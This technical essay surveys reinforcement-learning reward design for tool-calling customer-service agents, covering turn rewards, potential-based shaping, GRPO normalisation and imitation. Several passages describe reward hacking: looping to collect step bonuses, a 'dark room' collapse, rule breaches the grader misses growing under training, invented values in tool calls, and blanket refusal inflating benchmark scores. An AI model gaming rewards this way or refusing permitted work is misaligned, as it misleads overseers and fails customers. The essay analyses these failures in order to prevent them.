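Turn rewards that look sensible can still fail. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained airline service agents on τ-bench, where each task comes with a list of correct tool calls. They gave 1 point for a call that matched the list exactly, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for a lookup and 0.1 for any other change to the database. They subtracted 0.1 for an error and 0.2 for a duplicate call.

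The test used 50 airline tasks from *τ²-Bench*, with four tries at each. A 30-billion-parameter model passed 58.0% before this training, 68.0% after training on outcomes alone, and 54.0% after training with the turn rewards.

Modecrua and colleagues noticed that the turn rewards and the outcome reward could conflict. Their training method, MT-GRPO, computes separate advantages for the two and adds them. If two of four rollouts fail, each failed one has an outcome advantage of −0.87. A lookup in a failed rollout might have a turn advantage of +0.05, for a total of −0.82, so training discourages an action that the designers meant to encourage. Across all lookups, the researchers report an average turn advantage of +0.05 and an average total of −0.65.

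Their remedy, Iterative Reward Calibration, sets the turn rewards from data:

1. Collect rollouts and sort the turns into types of action. The first analysis used 5,952 rollouts.
2. For each type, measure how strongly its presence in a rollout correlates with success.
3. Make the reward for that type proportional to the correlation, or 0 if the correlation is weak.
4. Calculate the advantages that these rewards would produce, and check that each type has the intended sign.
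5. Repeat until no signs are wrong, which took two or three rounds.

The first round produced these changes:

| Type of turn | Passing rollouts | Failing rollouts | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a correct call | 68.4% | 1.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Partial match | 54.2% | 45.8% | 0.5 to 0.99 | Unchanged |
| Lookup | 50.1% | 50.0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 1.0% | 2.6% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
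| Error | 12.0% | 88.0% | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The percentages seem to mix two measures, since some rows add up to about 100 and others don't. Modecrua and colleagues also used the gaps more as a guide than as a formula. The penalty for errors stayed the same, even though errors had the largest negative gap.

The researchers changed the advantage calculation as well. They discounted later rewards by 10% per turn, so an outcome ten turns away counts for about 35% of its value, and multiplied the separate outcome advantage by 0.3. On recorded rollouts, this removed the wrong signs. The results for the 30B model were:

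| Training | Passed | Passed on all four tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | Not reported |
| Ordinary GRPO, outcome only | 54.0% | 30% |
| MT-GRPO, outcome only | 68.0% | 44% |
| MT-GRPO, first turn rewards | 54.0% | 28% |
| First turn rewards, new advantage calculation | 56.5% | 32% |
| Calibrated turn rewards | 69.5% | 53% |

Calibration raised the pass rate by 11.5 points over the starting model, but by only 1.5 points over outcome-only training, which is three conversations in 200. The gain in success on all four attempts at a task is larger, but 53% of 50 tasks isn't a whole number, so that figure must come from rounding or from a different number of runs.

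The fall to 54% is also weak evidence against turn rewards. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the outcome-only run. They attribute another 25% to outcome-only training concentrating on the decisive turns, and 5%, or 0.7 points, to the conflicting signs. They don't show how they calculated these shares. The two runs also differed in length (60 steps and 187), and ordinary GRPO fell to 54.0% without any turn rewards. Even outcome-only training would have given the lookup in the example −0.87, slightly lower than −0.82. Checking the signs takes little effort and can catch a real mistake, but these runs don't show that the mistake did much harm.

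### Why lookups still need credit

Calibration gave lookups a reward of 0 because passing and failing agents both make them, but they can still be necessary. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that each successful shop conversation in *τ²-Bench* needed a chain of five to eight tool calls. In every success, the final change to the database used IDs that earlier lookups had returned. But in 98% of rollouts, all the measurable progress in the database came at a single turn, so a reward for that progress gives all the credit to that turn and none to the lookups.

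Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Qwen3-14B for one update on the same rollouts, with the credit distributed in different ways. They scored the results on held-out tasks from 0 to 1:

| Reward and where the credit went | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail, on every turn | 0.484 |
| Partial credit for the final database, on every turn | 0.563 |
| The same partial credit, only on turns that made progress | 0.510 |
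| The same partial credit, only on random turns | 0.513 |

Crediting the turns that made progress worked no better than crediting random turns. Spreading the credit over the whole conversation worked better than either. The partial credit didn't have to be precise, since a version with only three levels scored 0.560.

A second experiment used a different model and benchmark and kept the total credit fixed. Concentrating that credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with spreading it over all turns. Spreading it over every tool call eliminated the drop. Both experiments measured a single update, so the effect of a full training run could differ. They also only redistributed outcome credit, without adding new information such as a judge's verdict that a particular reply broke a rule. Still, a team that gets too little signal from pass-or-fail outcomes should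 probably try partial credit at the end before writing a reward for every step.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding loops

If an agent almost never finishes a procedure, the team may need to reward progress through it. But if each useful action earns a bonus, the agent may repeat the action instead of finishing. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A service agent that earns 0.3 per lookup has a similar reason to keep looking things up.

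Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state of the task a number called its potential, Φ, and adds this reward for moving from one state to the next:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. At the returns desk, the potential could be 0.1 for each completed step that still holds. With γ at 1, a conversation in which the agent changes its mind about the details gives:

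| Event | Steps that hold | Fixed bonus per step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent verifies the customer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent reads back the details | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Customer says yes | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent changes the details, so the last two steps lapse | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Agent reads back the new details | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Customer says yes again | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 0.5 | 0.3 |

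An agent that changes the details for no reason gains 0.2 with the fixed bonus but nothing with shaping. Single steps in a loop can still earn positive rewards, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but no policy can raise its total reward by looping.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding the shaping reward does not change which policies are optimal. Shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, the state's potential, so their ranking stays the same. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other kind of added reward for moving between states has this guarantee. They report that shaping can substantially reduce learning time. In one of their tests, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order, which is similar to following the steps of a procedure.

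Without discounting, all conversations must end at the same potential, whether they succeed or fail. In the example, the conversation would therefore end with a shaping reward of −0.3, which brings the shaping total to zero. If basic GRPO adds up all the rewards in a rollout before comparing rollouts, the shaping rewards cancel out and have no effect on training. Shaping can help only when the algorithm credits turns separately, as PPO does with its value model. If a team leaves out the final −0.3, the agent keeps partial credit for the steps it completed, but the guarantee no longer holds.

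*TRACE* estimates a state's value from the probability a frozen model assigns to the correct answer, then rewards each tool call according to how much that value changes. This removes the need to write a potential function by hand. The method suits research questions with one known answer better than conversations in which several replies would be acceptable.

### How GRPO can magnify a tiny reward

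Designers often multiply a shaping reward by a small coefficient so that it can't outweigh the reward for success. GRPO's normalisation can cancel that coefficient, just as it cancels the weights on signals. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, demonstrated this with agents that performed household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next. It earned 10 points for completing the task and 0.1 times any improvement in its prediction score, so the prediction rewards could never add up to more than 0.1.

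In a group where every rollout fails, however, those small rewards may be the only difference. If s is a rollout's total improvement in prediction and λ the coefficient, then

advantage = (λ × s − λ × mean of s) ÷ (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) ÷ standard deviation of s.

The coefficient λ cancels, so the advantages are the same whether it is 0.1 or 0.001. This holds as long as nothing else, such as a penalty for invalid actions, varies more than the shaping reward.

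Wang's agents learned to stay where their predictions would come true. Prediction accuracy reached 100%, and success fell to about zero. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't just sit in a dark room. Reducing the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse. The table shows how a 4-billion-parameter model did on 140 games after different kinds of training:

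| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward | 42.9% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 0.7% |
| The same, discarding groups in which every rollout failed | 40.7% |
| The same, normalising the prediction reward separately | 27.9% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 57.9% |

Leaving out the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward still did not help. This fix may not suit every task, because the same change left a model with no correctly formatted outputs in GDPO's tool-calling tests. Nothing Wang tried after a collapse restored the agent, so a team has to prevent the problem or catch it early. A simple warning rule, based partly on near-perfect predictions and unusually long episodes, detected three later collapses 13 to 73 steps ahead.

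Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee didn't formally cover this reward, because its potential depended on the model's own predictions. A potential based on completed procedure steps avoids that flaw, but small rewards are still magnified. In a group of failed conversations, one extra step worth 0.01 can have as much influence as a completed return in another group. This may be useful if the step brings the agent closer to finishing, but dangerous if the agent can earn the reward and then stall. Wang ran most of the variants only once and used a single model family, although the collapse also appeared in a simulated web shop.

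### Asking before acting

Some steps matter because they must come before others. For example, an agent that needs an order number should ask for it before filing the return. *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on requests that lacked a required value. The model identified the missing value in its reasoning in 95% of responses but asked the user for it in only 65%. In one case, it concluded that it should ask for a phone number and then called the tool with an invented one.

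Lu and colleagues built about 30,000 training situations by editing recorded tool use. In some, the agent has everything it needs. In others, it has to ask the user, look something up, decline or stop. Asking adds no reward by itself. If the agent acts before it has the required information, the attempt ends with a reward of 0. If it asks and then makes the correct call, the reward is 0.8, because each step before the correct call reduces the reward by a fifth. An unnecessary extra call halves the reward to 0.4. Asking therefore raises the reward only when a value is missing, and otherwise lowers it.

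A second signal scores individual tokens. It uses a frozen copy of the original model to compare how likely each token is in the current situation and in a paired one, for example with the order number missing and with it present. Reasoning that assumes the order number is known gets a negative score when the number is missing. This signal can train the model even when every rollout in a group earns the same outcome reward.

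| Qwen3-8B | Multi-turn accuracy | Hallucination with no tool available | Hallucination with only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.5% | 59.8% | 28.2% |
| Outcome rewards on the new situations | 53.0% | 62.2% | 30.3% |
| Outcome rewards and token signal | 55.2% | 56.1% | 25.0% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the new situations and their outcome rewards, but hallucination fell only when the token signal was used, and even then it remained common. Among responses that identified a missing value, the share that correctly asked for it rose from 68.8% to 83.2%. When the value was available, the agent still chose the right call in 97.1% of cases, compared with 97.7% before, so it hardly became more hesitant. The training used short interactions with recorded replies, so it is unclear how reliably the agent would ask for missing values in a long conversation with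 a customer who changes the request.

### Separate credit for strategy and wording

A turn can fail because the agent chose the wrong step or because it carried out the right step badly, and a single score can't distinguish these faults. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents. An Expert Agent chooses up to five skills for the turn from a fixed list, and a Customer Service Agent writes the reply. The first is rewarded for matching a teacher model's sequence of skills, and the second for replies that score well with a GPT-4 judge.

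Xu and colleagues tested their method, GOPO, by measuring how completely and quickly agents finished the key tasks in shopping and service dialogues. With a 7B model, GOPO scored 0.924 on one shopping dataset, compared with 0.858 for PPO. The gap was smaller on the public MultiWOZ dataset, where GOPO scored 0.754 and PPO scored 0.750. Removing the Expert Agent from a 14B version lowered its score from 0.948 to 0.937 on the shopping dataset and from 0.851 to 0.802 on customer-service data.

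These comparisons don't isolate the value of separate credit, because removing the Expert Agent removes the planning as well as its reward. Planning alone raised the score on the customer-service data from 0.182 for an untrained agent without the Expert Agent to 0.637 for an untrained pair. Xu and colleagues present GOPO as a way to enforce operating procedures, but they don't count broken rules.

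The strategy reward would need changes before it could enforce an order of steps. It gives the most weight to the teacher's first skill and discounts skills that appear later in the agent's own sequence. Suppose the teacher's sequence is to verify the customer, look up the order and explain the decision. An agent that swaps the first two steps still earns 84% of the full reward. As published, the formula also rewards repeating a step, unless the software forbids repeats. Listing verification three times scores 1.59, compared with 1.0 for the correct sequence.

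### Which steps need their own reward

A procedure step needs its own signal if the agent can skip it and still pass the check at the end. Looking up an order usually doesn't need one, because the agent can't file the return without the details. Verifying identity does. A customer may already have given a user ID, and the final database would be correct whether or not the agent verified it. For the returns desk, this gives:

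| Requirement | Where to put the reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | End check only, with its credit spread over every turn |
| File the right return | End check, with partial credit if full success is rare |
| Verify identity and get a clear yes before a change | Penalty on the turn that makes the change too early |
| Ask for a missing order number | No reward for filing if the agent invented the number |
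| Never promise a refund to another card | Penalty on the turn that makes the promise |
| Explain things clearly and kindly | Judge's score for each reply |

The penalties belong on the turns where a breach occurs, because a penalty applied only to the final score would also discourage the correct turns around the breach. This is an inference, since none of these experiments compared the same penalty in both places.

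Positive rewards for intermediate steps need stronger justification. They make sense when the agent rarely finishes the task, partial credit at the end hasn't helped, and the agent can't get more reward by repeating or undoing a step. The team should then calculate the advantages on recorded rollouts, including groups in which every rollout failed, and check for advantages with the wrong sign and magnified bonuses. It should also train a comparison model with the same rewards moved to random turns, as Zhou and colleagues did. If that model does just as well, the team can drop the step rewards and keep the check at the end.

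## Doing better than the demonstrations within the rules

Credit for a good turn helps only if the model sometimes produces one. Most service agents start with supervised fine-tuning, so what they can do at first depends heavily on their demonstrations.

If a shop's clerks handle 30% of calls excellently and break a rule in 2%, a perfect imitator will do the same. If the shop removes the worst calls from the training data, the model will tend towards the quality of the calls that remain. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, distinguish beating the average demonstration from beating the best one. An agent that handled 60% of calls excellently would beat the average, even if a good clerk could have given every one of its replies.

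### Making rare good replies common

Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the model's drift from its starting point. If training could find the best possible solution, each reply would end up with

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ total,

where the total is the sum of starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) over all replies, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same formula.

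A model might give plain compliant replies 80% of the time, excellent compliant ones 10% and excellent rule-breaking ones 10%. With β at 1, a reward of 2 for excellence multiplies each of the 10% shares by exp(2), or 7.39. The three values become 0.8, 0.739 and 0.739, and dividing each by their total of 2.278 gives the second column of figures below. Subtracting 5 for breaking a rule lowers the reward for rule-breaking replies to −3, which gives the third column.

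| Kind of reply | Start | Excellence earns 2 | Excellence earns 2, a breach costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, compliant | 80% | 35% | 52% |
| Excellent, compliant | 10% | 32% | 48% |
| Excellent, rule-breaking | 10% | 32% | 0.3% |

The first reward more than triples the share of excellent compliant replies, but it raises the share of rule-breaking ones by the same factor. With the penalty, nearly half the replies are excellent and almost none break a rule, although the model hasn't learned any new replies.

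The result depends on which breaches the grader misses. If it misses a random tenth of them, the average penalty falls to 4.5 and still only 0.5% of replies break the rules. But if a tenth of the breaches are of a kind the grader never flags, that kind grows from 1% of replies to 4.6%. The hotel negotiator's claims about nearby hotels may have spread this way.

Training can reinforce only the replies it samples, so a reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but training may never sample a very rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 256 rollouts has a 23% chance of including it, and a long run will sample it many times. If it occurs once in a million, 100 such batches together have only a 2.5% chance of including it.

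Training can still produce conversations better than any of the demonstrations by combining habits from several of them. Suppose one clerk explains refusals well, another always reads back the details, and a third calms angry customers. If the fine-tuned model does each of these in 20% of conversations, independently, it does all three in 0.8%. About 6% of groups of eight sampled conversations would contain at least one such conversation, and GRPO could then reinforce the combination, even though no clerk demonstrated it.

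### The dispute over new abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only brings out those the starting model already has. They usually test this by sampling repeatedly and measuring *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more common, the starting model's pass@k should catch up with the trained model's when k is large enough.

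Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models did better with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

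Lucky guesses could explain part of this, since a wrong argument can still end in the right answer. The researchers read the reasoning behind rare successes on school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the starting model solved, at least one solution was sound. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that after reinforcement learning, more questions lost a verified solution than gained one.

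The pattern doesn't always hold. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on the AIME competition, a 7-billion-parameter starting model caught up with its trained version, but a 32-billion-parameter one never did. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that *ProRL* (2025) found longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve.

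Cai and colleagues attribute the usual limit to problems that every rollout fails, which give GRPO no training signal. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find those at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. They repeated this cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had never solved. But the number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, so the new models also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved. Because the teacher supplied part of the solution, these results support combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, not using reinforcement learning alone.

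Tests on agents are more relevant to a service desk, because an agent can use one result to choose its next action. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions within 64 attempts at each. It solved 73 after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and 81 when trained with GRPO instead. Both kinds of training used the same 200 problems.

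The GRPO model gained five questions over the starting model and lost one, which could easily be chance. Compared with the fine-tuned model, it gained nine and lost one, which is more convincing. Fine-tuning had also made the searches less varied. In 64 attempts at a question, the starting model used 40 different sequences of searches on average, the GRPO model 46 and the fine-tuned model 15. Zhai and colleagues built the demonstrations from the dataset's own answer key, so they may have been more uniform than transcripts from real clerks. On a single attempt, however, which is all a customer gets, the GRPO model did slightly worse than the starting model (33.5% against 36.3%).

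The dispute therefore matters less to a shop than it seems to. The shop mostly needs the model to do reliably what it already does occasionally, and both sides agree that reinforcement learning can achieve this. They disagree about behaviour that the model almost never produces, and for that behaviour the shop has to decide whether to write examples.

### Joining skills into a procedure

An operating procedure combines skills that a model may already have separately. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested whether that is enough. The task used two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Small models learned the operations from examples, then trained with GRPO on problems that needed two to four operations in sequence. The reward required every step to be right. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on a single attempt were:

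| Examples before reinforcement learning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never combined | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, plus 100 combined problems | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both operations, plus 300 combined problems | 75.1% | 98.8% |
| One operation, plus 300 combined problems | 0.3% | 17.2% |

The model in the first row performed each operation perfectly but never completed a sequence, so there was no success to reinforce. A Gemma model with the same preparation also scored zero on the test problems before reinforcement learning, but reached 47.6% afterward. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

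Other experiments give conflicting results on what the model needs before reinforcement learning. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt only if it had first mastered each skill separately. The model in the last row of Qu's table is an exception, since it improved despite failing almost every isolated test of the second operation. *Select and Improve* (2026), like Qu, found that separate mastery isn't sufficient. Its model could solve the individual parts of chained algebra problems, but reinforcement learning brought no improvement when the fine-tuning data contained no chained examples.

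Training on combined tasks seems safer than training on each skill separately. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on separate skills didn't reliably improve tasks that combine them. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part ones from 40.3% to 69.4%. A shop should therefore train its agent on whole returns, including awkward ones, instead of on identity checks and refund rules separately. The tasks in both papers have definite answers, and none involves a customer.

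Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied what training changes in longer tasks by scoring a model's next action before and after training in the same situations. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of coding situations and 42.8% of situations in a simple game, but in 67.3% and 65.7% when the researchers inserted a mistake just before. It had become better at recovering from errors and keeping a long attempt on track, while its typical step was no better and sometimes worse.

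That is a problem for an agent with irreversible tools, because it can't correct the mistake after sending money to the wrong card. The trained models also lost most or all of their lead when Zhu and colleagues allowed few turns, as an impatient customer might. Varying the turn limit during training helped at every limit they tested and reduced the decline in single steps. For refunds, the shop still needs the penalties on individual turns and the software block.

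### Inferring a reward from ranked demonstrations

The idea of learning from imperfect examples without copying their faults is older than language-model agents. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) started with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a network to score each moment of a demonstration so that better-ranked demonstrations get higher totals, using the same pairwise comparison as the reward models that score replies. An agent then trains to maximise the learned score.

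An agent trained from ranked demonstrations can outperform the best of them. If each higher-ranked robot run covers more ground, the reward network can learn to reward distance, and the agent can then travel farther than in any run in the data. In video games and simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

Ranking takes human effort, so D-REX, a later method by Brown, Goo and Niekum, ranks attempts automatically. It trains an imitator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and assumes that noisier attempts are worse. This also beat the demonstrator by a wide margin in several games and robot tasks. It would probably work badly for a service desk, where random noise mostly produces incoherent text. The network would learn to recognise coherent replies, which the model can already write.

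Brown and colleagues also prove when an agent is certain to beat the average demonstration. The gap between the best possible performance and the demonstrators' must be larger than

policy error + 2 × largest reward error ÷ (1 − γ),

where the policy error measures how far the agent's behaviour is from the best possible, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If γ is 0.95 and the learned reward is wrong by at most 0.01 at any step, the second term alone is 0.4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may improve without meeting it. Still, it suggests that the better the clerks already are, the more accurate the grader has to be.

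Preference pairs such as the hotel negotiator's serve the same purpose as these rankings and carry the same risk. If the callers who win the most agreements also exaggerate the most, the network may learn to score exaggeration highly, and the agent may exaggerate more than any caller did. A company can reduce this risk by ranking only calls that follow the rules and scoring violations with a separate grader.

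### Gains over imitation in service agents

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained service agents in conversation with a simulated customer played by GPT-4o. They first fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 2,000 synthetic conversations from nine scenarios, which people and another model had checked. They then ran GRPO on 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench, with eight rollouts per task and a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They also trained a version without the demonstrations. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores on *τ²-Bench* and on the multi-turn part of a function-calling test.

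| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Demonstrations only | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 61.6 | 41.0 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Both | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 28.4 |

Combining imitation with reinforcement learning gave the best result on every test. The retail and airline gains are the largest, but the reinforcement learning used tasks from earlier versions of those two domains, so telecom and function calling are fairer tests. In telecom, imitation lowered the model's score below its starting point, and reinforcement learning then raised it above that point. In function calling, reinforcement learning helped only after training on demonstrations. The 8-billion-parameter model's telecom score also fell and recovered, but its function-calling score fell from 15.4 to 14.6 during reinforcement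 learning.

These agents outperformed imitation, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how the models that wrote the demonstrations would have scored on these tests, so we can't tell whether the agents outperformed those models too. They also don't count broken rules separately. During training, they dropped the benchmark's requirement to tell the customer certain facts because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent could therefore earn full reward while leaving out something the customer needed to know, or while promising a refund it never made.

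The food-delivery agent trained with a voucher ceiling came closer to what a shop wants, since it achieved higher satisfaction than its fine-tuned version while giving out fewer vouchers. But this comparison, too, was with a model trained to imitate demonstrations rather than with human staff.

### How much to imitate and what to seed

These results suggest the following order of training:

1. Fine-tune on varied demonstrations that keep the rules, until the model completes most kinds of request at least occasionally.
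2. Sample many attempts at each kind of request, and count those that both succeed and keep every rule.
3. Write a few complete examples of any compliant behaviour that never appears, and fine-tune briefly on them.
4. Run reinforcement learning with the rule penalties in place from the first update.
5. Sample again, and repeat the third and fourth steps for whatever is still missing.

No experiment has tested this exact sequence on a service agent. The repeated sampling comes from Cai and colleagues' work in mathematics, and the small set of complete examples comes from both their work and Qu's. Liu's assistant for investment advisers was trained in a similar way, but its training ended with DPO to remove violations that its checker had missed.

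The right amount of imitation is easier to judge by sampling the agent's attempts than by counting demonstrations. Too little leaves the agent without successes to reinforce, and too much may narrow its strategies, as in the search experiment. Qu reports that *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that a model that scores higher after fine-tuning can do worse after reinforcement learning, and that whether a model succeeds at least once in many attempts is a better predictor. A shop could save several versions during fine-tuning and continue with the one that handles the widest range of requests compliantly within, say, 64 attempts.

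With that many attempts, a behaviour that occurs in 5% of attempts has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs in 1% has only a 47% chance. Failing to see a behaviour therefore doesn't prove that training can't find it. Gemma's six lucky problems show why it is useful to sample the training tasks themselves, since a separate test set may miss the few successes that matter.

The best behaviour to seed with examples is one that the shop values, that follows the rules, and that the model almost never completes. At the returns desk, the model might often refuse the Mastercard refund and often file returns, but hardly ever do both in a conversation with an angry customer. The examples should show the whole conversation, from the identity check to the gift-card refund. Qu needed 100 to 300 examples for a toy task, and Cai and colleagues needed 20 per round for mathematics,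 so neither figure is a reliable guide to how many the returns desk needs. Each example needs careful checking, because reinforcement learning will make whatever it contains more common, including an unsupported claim that the grader can't detect.

### How tightly to hold the model to its start

A weaker drift penalty lets good behaviour become more common, but also lets the model exploit what the grader misses. The table uses the earlier example, in which excellent work adds 2 to the reward, a breach subtracts 5, and the grader never flags one kind of breach.

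| Penalty strength β | Excellent, compliant | Breaches the grader catches | Breaches it never catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 46% | 0.3% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 80% | Below 0.01% | 8.0% |

At every strength of the drift penalty, there is one uncaught breach for every ten excellent compliant replies, the same ratio as at the start. The penalty can't improve this ratio because both kinds of reply earn the same reward, so only a better grader or a starting model with fewer such breaches can. Meanwhile, the rate of flagged breaches falls almost to zero, so a shop that relied only on its own grader would believe the agent had become safer.

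The penalty strengths in this table don't carry over directly to real training runs. Zhao and colleagues used a strength of 0.001. At that strength, with a reward of 1 for success, the formula would multiply a successful reply's odds by exp(1,000), which is effectively no restraint. GRPO rescales the rewards, but not nearly enough to change this. Such a model probably stays near its starting point because it gets a limited number of updates. A small penalty doesn't reliably preserve variety, either. When Yue and colleagues added a penalty of 0.001, success on a single attempt stayed about the same, but pass@128 was much lower than without it.

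A shop should therefore test different penalty strengths and training lengths. It can save the model at intervals, have people check a sample of conversations from each version for violations, and keep the latest version whose violation rate hasn't risen. If that version still rarely writes excellent replies, improving the grader is safer than loosening the penalty.

### Comparing the agent with the people it learned from

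To show that an agent does better than its demonstrations, a shop has to compare its work with the clerks' work. It can set aside some of the clerks' conversations before training, stop each one at a random point, and have the agent write the next reply. Raters then choose between the clerk's reply and the agent's without knowing which is which. The clerk and the agent respond to the same situation, but this doesn't test whether the agent handles a whole conversation well. To test that, the shop can randomly assign similar new requests to clerks and to the agent, and have raters compare the transcripts.

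The agent passes if raters prefer it and it breaks the rules no more often than the clerks do. An agent that wins 60% of comparisons but breaks rules in 5% of conversations, compared with 2% for the clerks, may be winning because it breaks the rules. The hotel negotiator's showcased replies wouldn't pass without evidence for their claims about competitors.

Raters need the records that each side could see to tell supported claims from invented ones. They should also judge violations separately from quality, since they can miss a violation in a persuasive reply. The shop has to decide in advance whether the agent must beat the average clerk or the best one, because testing it against the best clerk requires separate comparisons with that clerk's conversations.

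Preference takes much less data to measure than compliance. If raters prefer the agent in 58% of 200 comparisons, its true rate is probably between 51% and 65%, which is enough to show an advantage. But if the agent and the clerks each break a rule in 2% of 1,000 conversations, the agent's true violation rate could still be about 1.2 percentage points higher than theirs. To narrow that margin to 0.5 points, the shop would need about 6,000 conversations from each.

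## Testing the agent and tracing failures to the reward

To compare the agent with the clerks, a shop has to score their conversations. The graders used in training are a poor choice for this because reinforcement learning has already pushed the agent toward whatever they score highly, including responses they score highly by mistake. The test needs new graders, with separate verdicts on whether the agent did the job and whether it kept the rules.

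### Two verdicts for each conversation

An agent can earn a respectable overall score by refusing too often. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ²-Bench*, the agent has to prevent a forbidden change, so an agent that refused every request could pass almost half of them. Kang and colleagues therefore scored the two kinds of task separately. GPT 5.4, with the policy in its prompt, passed 87% of the tasks that called for a refusal but only 43% of those that called for a change. With added code that blocks forbidden tool calls, the figures were 97% and 21%. The overall score fell only from 64% to 58%, although the agent completed about half as many of the permitted changes. By contrast, only 7 of the 114 retail tasks call for a refusal, so the retail score is a weak test of guardrails.

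Polished wording doesn't affect code that checks the final database, so the same code can be used in both training and testing, as long as the test tasks are new. A judge model is more likely to be swayed by wording. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge kept passing answers that a different judge failed. The test should therefore use a judge from another model family, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

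That check matters because judges often flag a real error but explain it incorrectly. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three data-science specialists reviewed the errors that judge models had flagged in customer-service and coding conversations. About 88% of the errors flagged by the best judge were real, but only about 65% were both real and correctly explained. A developer who writes a new penalty straight from a judge's explanation will therefore sometimes penalise the wrong thing. The specialists reviewed only flagged errors, so these figures don't show how many errors the judges missed.

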